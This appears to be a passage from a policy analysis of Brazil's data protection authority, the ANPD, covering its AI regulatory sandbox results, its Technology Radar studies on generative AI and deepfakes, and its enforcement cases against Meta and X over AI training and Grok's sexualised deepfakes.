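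The first report therefore mainly provides evidence about running a sandbox, and some of its lessons are basic. Companies had been emailing their documents to the CIAAM/USP coordinator's university account, although the ANPD wanted them kept on a shared platform. The ANPD also found that participants needed guidance on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Finding such problems in a pilot is better than finding them in a larger programme, but a data protection authority might have been expected to settle how to share confidential documents before the tests began.

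### The second report: lower scores and a disputed label

The results from cycle 2 are more informative. The second report has no publication date, but Rijo described it on 10 October 2026, and the latest event it mentions is a meeting with Metatext on 31 July.

In cycle 1, the companies scored themselves against the UNESCO framework. In cycle 2, reviewers from the University of São Paulo checked the answers against documents and interviews, and Prevvine's score fell from 89 to 60. Part of the fall may reflect missing paperwork rather than bad practice, since the reviewers wanted proof. Either way, a regulator relying on Prevvine's own assessment would have had far too favourable a picture. This is only one company, but the result is a good argument for including outside checks in any future rule on self-assessment.

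The reviewers also rejected Prevvine's description of some of its data as anonymised. The LGPD generally does not apply to anonymised data, which nobody can link back to a person by reasonable means. Prevvine's data were only pseudonymised, so the LGPD still applies in full. A code might replace a patient's name in such data, but someone with the right additional information could still identify the patient. Cycle 3 is supposed to test whether the controls against re-identification work.

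This is the most useful legal result so far. Companies have a strong incentive to call data anonymous, because doing so can take the data outside the law's scope. The sandbox let the reviewers look at how the data were handled instead of accepting the label. The planned check on Metatext's banking data should give the ANPD a second case to compare.

Synapse scored 45, five points below the minimum, but the ANPD let it continue on conditions. The decision is defensible because a sandbox is meant to find and correct faults, and by removing Synapse the ANPD would have lost a third of its participants and its only transport project. But it also makes the minimum look optional. If the ANPD uses a pass mark in later programmes, it should say in advance when a company that fails may stay.

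It is to the ANPD's credit that it published both scores, despite its interest in presenting the sandbox as a success.

The ANPD has planned 20 AI inspections for 2026–2027, and Rijo sees the second report as the clearest public view so far of the criteria the agency is developing for them. Inspectors could reuse the report's technical questions and its comparison of claims with evidence. The UNESCO scores would be less useful, because the ANPD can penalise a company only for breaking a law that it enforces.

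### Evidence for the AI rule

A pilot with three companies can still teach the ANPD a lot about testing methods and typical mistakes. Small companies are also worth studying because they may have the most trouble understanding what the law requires. Many of them probably build on other companies' models. Companies report on the technical form whether an outside service updates automatically and whether they are warned first. If a supplier changes the model a medical product uses, the small company may be unable to explain why the product's answers have changed, and the ANPD needs to know who should be responsible then.

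But the ANPD can learn little from the sandbox about the developers that supply those models. The planned AI rule is meant to cover the use of personal data to train AI systems, and the largest questions about training concern companies that collect huge amounts of text and images. The ANPD would need to examine these companies' data sources, their legal grounds for using the data and how they respond to deletion requests. None of the three participants can show how a large developer handles these matters. The ANPD will have to get that evidence through investigations, which it can open whether or not a developer applies to the sandbox.

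ANPD staff were already drafting the AI rule in June 2026, but the ANPD expects consolidated regulatory suggestions from the sandbox only after cycle 6. The first two cycles took about four and a half months, from the start of testing to the July meeting with Metatext. At that pace, cycle 6 would end in late April 2027, although Insper had expected the project to finish by the end of 2026. Staff can use the early findings on self-assessment and anonymisation now, but they would have to delay the rule to use the full results.

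## The Technology Radar studies of generative AI

In the third volume of its Technology Radar (Radar Tecnológico), a series on new technologies and data protection, the ANPD examined how developers gather personal data and train models on it. *Generative artificial intelligence* (Costa, Cebrian and colleagues, 2026) explains the models, identifies privacy risks and makes a first attempt to relate them to the LGPD.

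Staff in the ANPD's technology department write the series for the general public. Some volumes cover smart cities, biometrics and facial recognition, and ways of checking users' ages. Number 6, on deepfakes, is the other volume mainly about generative AI. Both generative AI volumes carry a notice that the series does not aim at "establishing institutional positions", so a company cannot cite them as the ANPD's official reading of the law.

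ANPD staff wrote Number 3 in 2023 as an internal resource for other departments, and its references suggest that they updated it in early 2024. The Portuguese version came out on 29 November 2024, according to *Brazil’s ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI highlights the dual nature*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. The ANPD published a short English version for an international audience on 19 December 2024 (ANPD, 2024) and the full English text on 21 July 2026 (ANPD, 2026).

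The full English version opens with a warning that parts may be out of date, and some clearly are. The chapter on prospects describes Google's Gemini as a recent launch and expresses hope that new methods will let models solve mathematical problems with one right answer, which current models do routinely. It does not discuss AI agents. The legal chapter is less dated, but the ANPD reissued it without adding anything from its own cases against Meta and X, in which it had already addressed several questions the study leaves open.

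### How the models work

Costa and colleagues first distinguish discriminative from generative models. A discriminative model assigns a label or a number to its input, such as marking a card payment as probable fraud. A generative model learns the statistical features of its training data and produces new examples that resemble that data.

The Technology Radar studies describe two ways of building a generative model. In a generative adversarial network, one part produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the second part can no longer do so. A transformer turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, gives more weight to the parts that matter for the task, and writes its answer according to which words are most probable. Because a language model works from probabilities, it can write a fluent but false sentence, which specialists call a hallucination. The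 false claim may be about a real person and appear nowhere in the training data.

The account leaves out diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Popular image generators already used them in 2023. The deepfakes volume does cover diffusion models.

### Following one person's data

The legal chapter follows personal data through collection, processing, sharing and deletion. Suppose, for example, that a nurse in Recife wrote public posts in 2021 about her work and her depression. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saved them in a free archive such as Common Crawl, and an AI developer downloaded the archive.

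**Collection.** The LGPD still applies to public posts, so the developer needs a legal ground under Article 7, or under Article 11 for sensitive data such as health information. Costa and colleagues stress four principles: good faith, purpose, adequacy and necessity. The developer must deal fairly with the nurse, have a legitimate and specific purpose, use her data in a way that fits that purpose, and collect no more than the purpose requires. The site that hosted the posts has its own duty to protect them. If she deletes them in 2023, the archive still has its copy, and she probably does not know it exists.

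The study does not identify a legal ground that would fit. The obvious candidate for her posts about work is legitimate interest, which can allow a company to use data without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh its interest. The study does not discuss it, although it was a central issue in the Meta case almost five months before publication. The study also omits Article 7, paragraph 7, which lets companies use public data for new purposes if these are legitimate and specific and the person's rights are preserved. Developers need to know whether "training a general-purpose model" is specific enough. Legitimate interest is not available for the posts about depression, because Article 11 does not include it.

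During training, the developer uses the posts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The necessity principle allows large datasets, but the developer should remove or anonymise unneeded personal data before training begins. FPF points out that regulators are still working out how to apply this to models with many uses. It is difficult to say which data a model needs if nobody knows what it will be used for.

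Costa and colleagues are inconsistent about what happens to the nurse's data next. They first write that models do not store specific information, because the mathematics obscures it, though they accept that attackers can sometimes find out whose data a developer used. Later they describe the data as mathematically embedded in the model. The difference matters legally. If the weights contain her data, a deletion request could reach the model itself, and every company that downloads a copy would be processing her data. Otherwise, the developer might only have to delete her posts from its dataset.

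**Prompts.** A recruiter for a clinic now pastes the nurse's CV into a chatbot built on the model. Depending on the context, a user who enters someone else's data may become a "processing agent" with their own legal duties. The clinic almost certainly would, but someone asking about a cousin out of curiosity usually would not, because the LGPD exempts individuals' private, non-economic use. Costa and colleagues think making users responsible is not enough, because many do not understand the risks. They want developers to build in privacy protections and explain clearly what happens to prompts. But they do not say how the clinic and the developer should divide responsibility if the developer later trains on the CV.

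**False outputs.** The chatbot falsely replies that the nurse's last hospital dismissed her for stealing medicines. Costa and colleagues give a similar example about screening CVs, and treat the falsehood as a threat to the person's reputation, which Brazilian law protects as part of their image. They leave open who is responsible. They note that a developer's lack of intent may help its case where liability depends on fault, but helps less where liability is strict. They do not say which kind the LGPD imposes.

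The study also omits the LGPD's data quality principle, which seems to fit best. It entitles people to accurate data, and the nurse could use it to demand a correction. Making the correction is harder, because deleting her posts would not remove an accusation that was never in them. The developer could block answers about her, but this would leave the model unchanged. If the clinic's software then rejected her with no human involvement, she could also ask for a review under Article 20.

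The recruiter may forward the answer to another clinic, where the developer has no control over it. Costa and colleagues therefore call for a clear chain of accountability but do not design one. The developer may also share the model, which a hospital group may then train further on its own records.

The study discusses sharing a model together with giving access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, but the two should be distinguished. A developer can fix a fault for everyone at once if the model stays on its servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The nurse's chances of a remedy may depend on which method the developer chose.

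Prompts and answers can become training data for a model's next version, so the processing has no obvious end. Costa and colleagues hold that everyone in the supply chain remains accountable until the data are definitively gone. They do not say whether a developer must ever retrain a model to remove the data, or what would count as proof of removal.

The study's most practical proposal is that, for transparency, developers should document which data sources they used, how they filtered them and what they did to keep personal data out. The ANPD could check these records against the datasets, much as the sandbox reviewers compared companies' claims with evidence. But the study does not list what the records must include.

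The legal analysis also does not cover the study's own Brazilian examples, which are a writing assistant at the federal audit court, a tool to help hospitals use antibiotics properly, and a Banco do Brasil assistant for staff who serve customers. The bank planned to improve its assistant through continued use and training, but the study does not discuss whether customers' conversations would become training data.

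### How much weight companies should give it

Lawyers who advise companies have taken the study seriously. Furtado writes in *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI* that it is not binding but is important guidance that organisations should not overlook. FPF more cautiously sees the study as a sign of how the ANPD may interpret the law in future, and emphasises the balance between rights and innovation, both of which the LGPD recognises.

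FPF's reading is closer to the text. "What the ANPD expects" is a strong description of a study that disclaims institutional positions and leaves most of the difficult questions open. Still, companies would be unwise to ignore it, because Lucas Anjos, who co-wrote it, is now the superintendent in charge of the ANPD's technology work, and his staff's views may well influence the AI rule. But a company could follow every suggestion and still face a penalty, since the study does not commit the ANPD to anything.

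Researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, compared the main generative AI platforms' documents with basic duties under the LGPD and the ANPD's rules. CTS-FGV's *Serviços de IA generativa* (2026) reports that no platform met all of them. The comparison covers only what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do, but disclosure is itself one of the duties and the easiest to check from outside.

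### The 2026 volume on deepfakes

Number 6, *Deepfakes* (Alkmin, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 29 July 2026. It has 163 pages to number 3's 35 and is better documented. It reviews articles, technical documents and reports from 2017 to 2026, and defines a deepfake as a highly realistic simulation of a person's identity or actions, made or altered with AI. It also explains how the main techniques work, how people misuse them in Brazil, and how other countries regulate them.

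The volume has better evidence on scraping than number 3. It describes an audit by Hong and colleagues of DataComp CommonPool, an open dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text. The auditors examined about 0.1% of it and found thousands of personal documents, including passports, credit cards and driving licences, as well as identifiable faces. The audit shows that personal data can remain in a dataset even after attempts to remove them.

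Alkmin and colleagues also take firmer legal positions. They consider valid consent unworkable for mass scraping, because people cannot consent to uses they don't know about. They reject the argument that making a post public permits any use of it. They also note that legitimate interest is not a legal ground for processing sensitive data, which include biometric data linked to a person.

Together, these points could leave a commercial image generator with no practical legal ground for training on scraped faces. Much depends on when a photograph becomes biometric data. The volume's table of data categories classes facial patterns as sensitive when a company processes them to identify, authenticate or single out a person. A developer could argue that it trains on millions of faces only to learn what faces look like in general, and so singles out nobody. That argument is weaker for a tool that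 puts a particular woman's face on another body. The volume does not settle whether training on faces counts as processing sensitive data.

For high-risk uses, Alkmin and colleagues recommend fuller records, risk assessments, limits on how long companies keep data, access controls and, where appropriate, a data protection impact report. They also favour digital watermarks and records of a file's origin. They do not expect detection software to solve the problem. In a 2025 comparison by Moraes and Batista, three detection tools gave uncertain answers about genuine footage, including an old episode of the television comedy *Chaves*, as well as about fakes, so people still need to check the results.

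Like number 3, the volume creates no obligations, as Martins and Gomes make clear in *Beyond detection*. A company that disregards the volume's advice on watermarks breaks no rule by doing so. But the volume came out two months after two presidential decrees that do create obligations. Decree 12,976 of 20 May 2026 forbids internet services from using AI to generate or alter intimate images of other people, and requires AI services to detect and block such requests. Martins and Gomes note that the decrees gave the ANPD powers to oversee these duties.

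### The cases against Meta and X

The ANPD took its first major action against a generative AI developer before either study was public. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that covered training generative AI on personal data, and to stop such processing in all its products in Brazil, as Campos Thomaz's *ANPD determina suspensão cautelar do tratamento de dados pessoais para treinamento* (2024) reported. FPF's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers the suspension, the ANPD's decision to uphold it and a proposed action plan. The main issues included legitimate interest, the right to opt out, transparency, sensitive data and children's data.

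At the end of August 2024 the ANPD let Meta resume training on adults' data under the plan. Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier to object, while the ban on using under-18s' data remained until a final decision. Developers could learn more from this outcome than from number 3, because the ANPD had shown it would tolerate training without consent, at least provisionally, if people received notice and could refuse. But an opt-out gives limited protection, because objecting after training does not remove the data from the model.

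The ANPD had also been investigating X since July 2024 over how it trained its chatbot Grok when the company announced a new policy on using posts for training, Agência Brasil (2024) reported. In December the ANPD gave X five days to stop training on under-18s' data, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024). It also told X to switch off the data-sharing options for those users. Both companies now faced a firm limit on children's data, but there was still no final ruling on the harder question of adults' data.

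A second case against X began in January 2026, after complaints that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. In a technical note, the ANPD (2026) reports that its inspectors tested free versions of Grok from 9 to 16 January, using pictures of a staff member and none of children. In the first test, they asked for nude images of a named person without uploading a photograph. Grok produced the images but blurred them and blocked the download.

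During the training inquiry, X had told the ANPD that it rated the general safety risks of Grok's data processing as minimal, but the safeguards it described covered only text. Given the many press reports of sexualised images, the inspectors concluded that X might have underestimated the risks. Prevvine's self-assessment in the sandbox raised the same doubt on a much smaller scale.

The note also answers two questions that number 3 leaves unclear. Synthetic content is personal data whenever it refers to an identifiable person, so producing it counts as processing under the LGPD. The platform is also not a neutral intermediary, because although a user writes the request, the harmful image exists only because the company built the tool into its service. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's false accusation against the nurse would be personal data, and the developer could not simply blame the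 recruiter. Enforcement staff wrote the note, and it is not a board ruling, but it commits the ANPD to more than the study does.

On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from generating such images, as IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* explains. Santiago (2026), in *Brazil takes cautious approach on non-consensual sexual images from X's Grok*, reported that the regulators wanted specific changes and did not see the whole platform as the problem. X said it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. The authorities checked and found that users could still make sexualised deepfakes, according to Firstpost. On 11 February they gave X five days to comply or face fines and legal action.

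The gentle first step caused a delay of about three weeks, during which the tool kept producing the images. But the authorities tested the company's claims and issued an order when the claims failed. MLex's *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* reported that X could expect a preliminary decision by the end of June 2026. The ANPD does not appear to have announced one since.

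The ANPD has widened its attention to other companies. In August, Panho (2026), in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, reported that the agency would check whether platforms and AI tools were following Brazil's internet rules. The ANPD is monitoring AI services, apps and app stores to find out how far they have carried out their duties under Decree 12,976 before it plans further inspections. On 27 November, O Tempo's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that Brazil was pressing AI platforms to prevent the creation of child sexual abuse images and stepping up enforcement.
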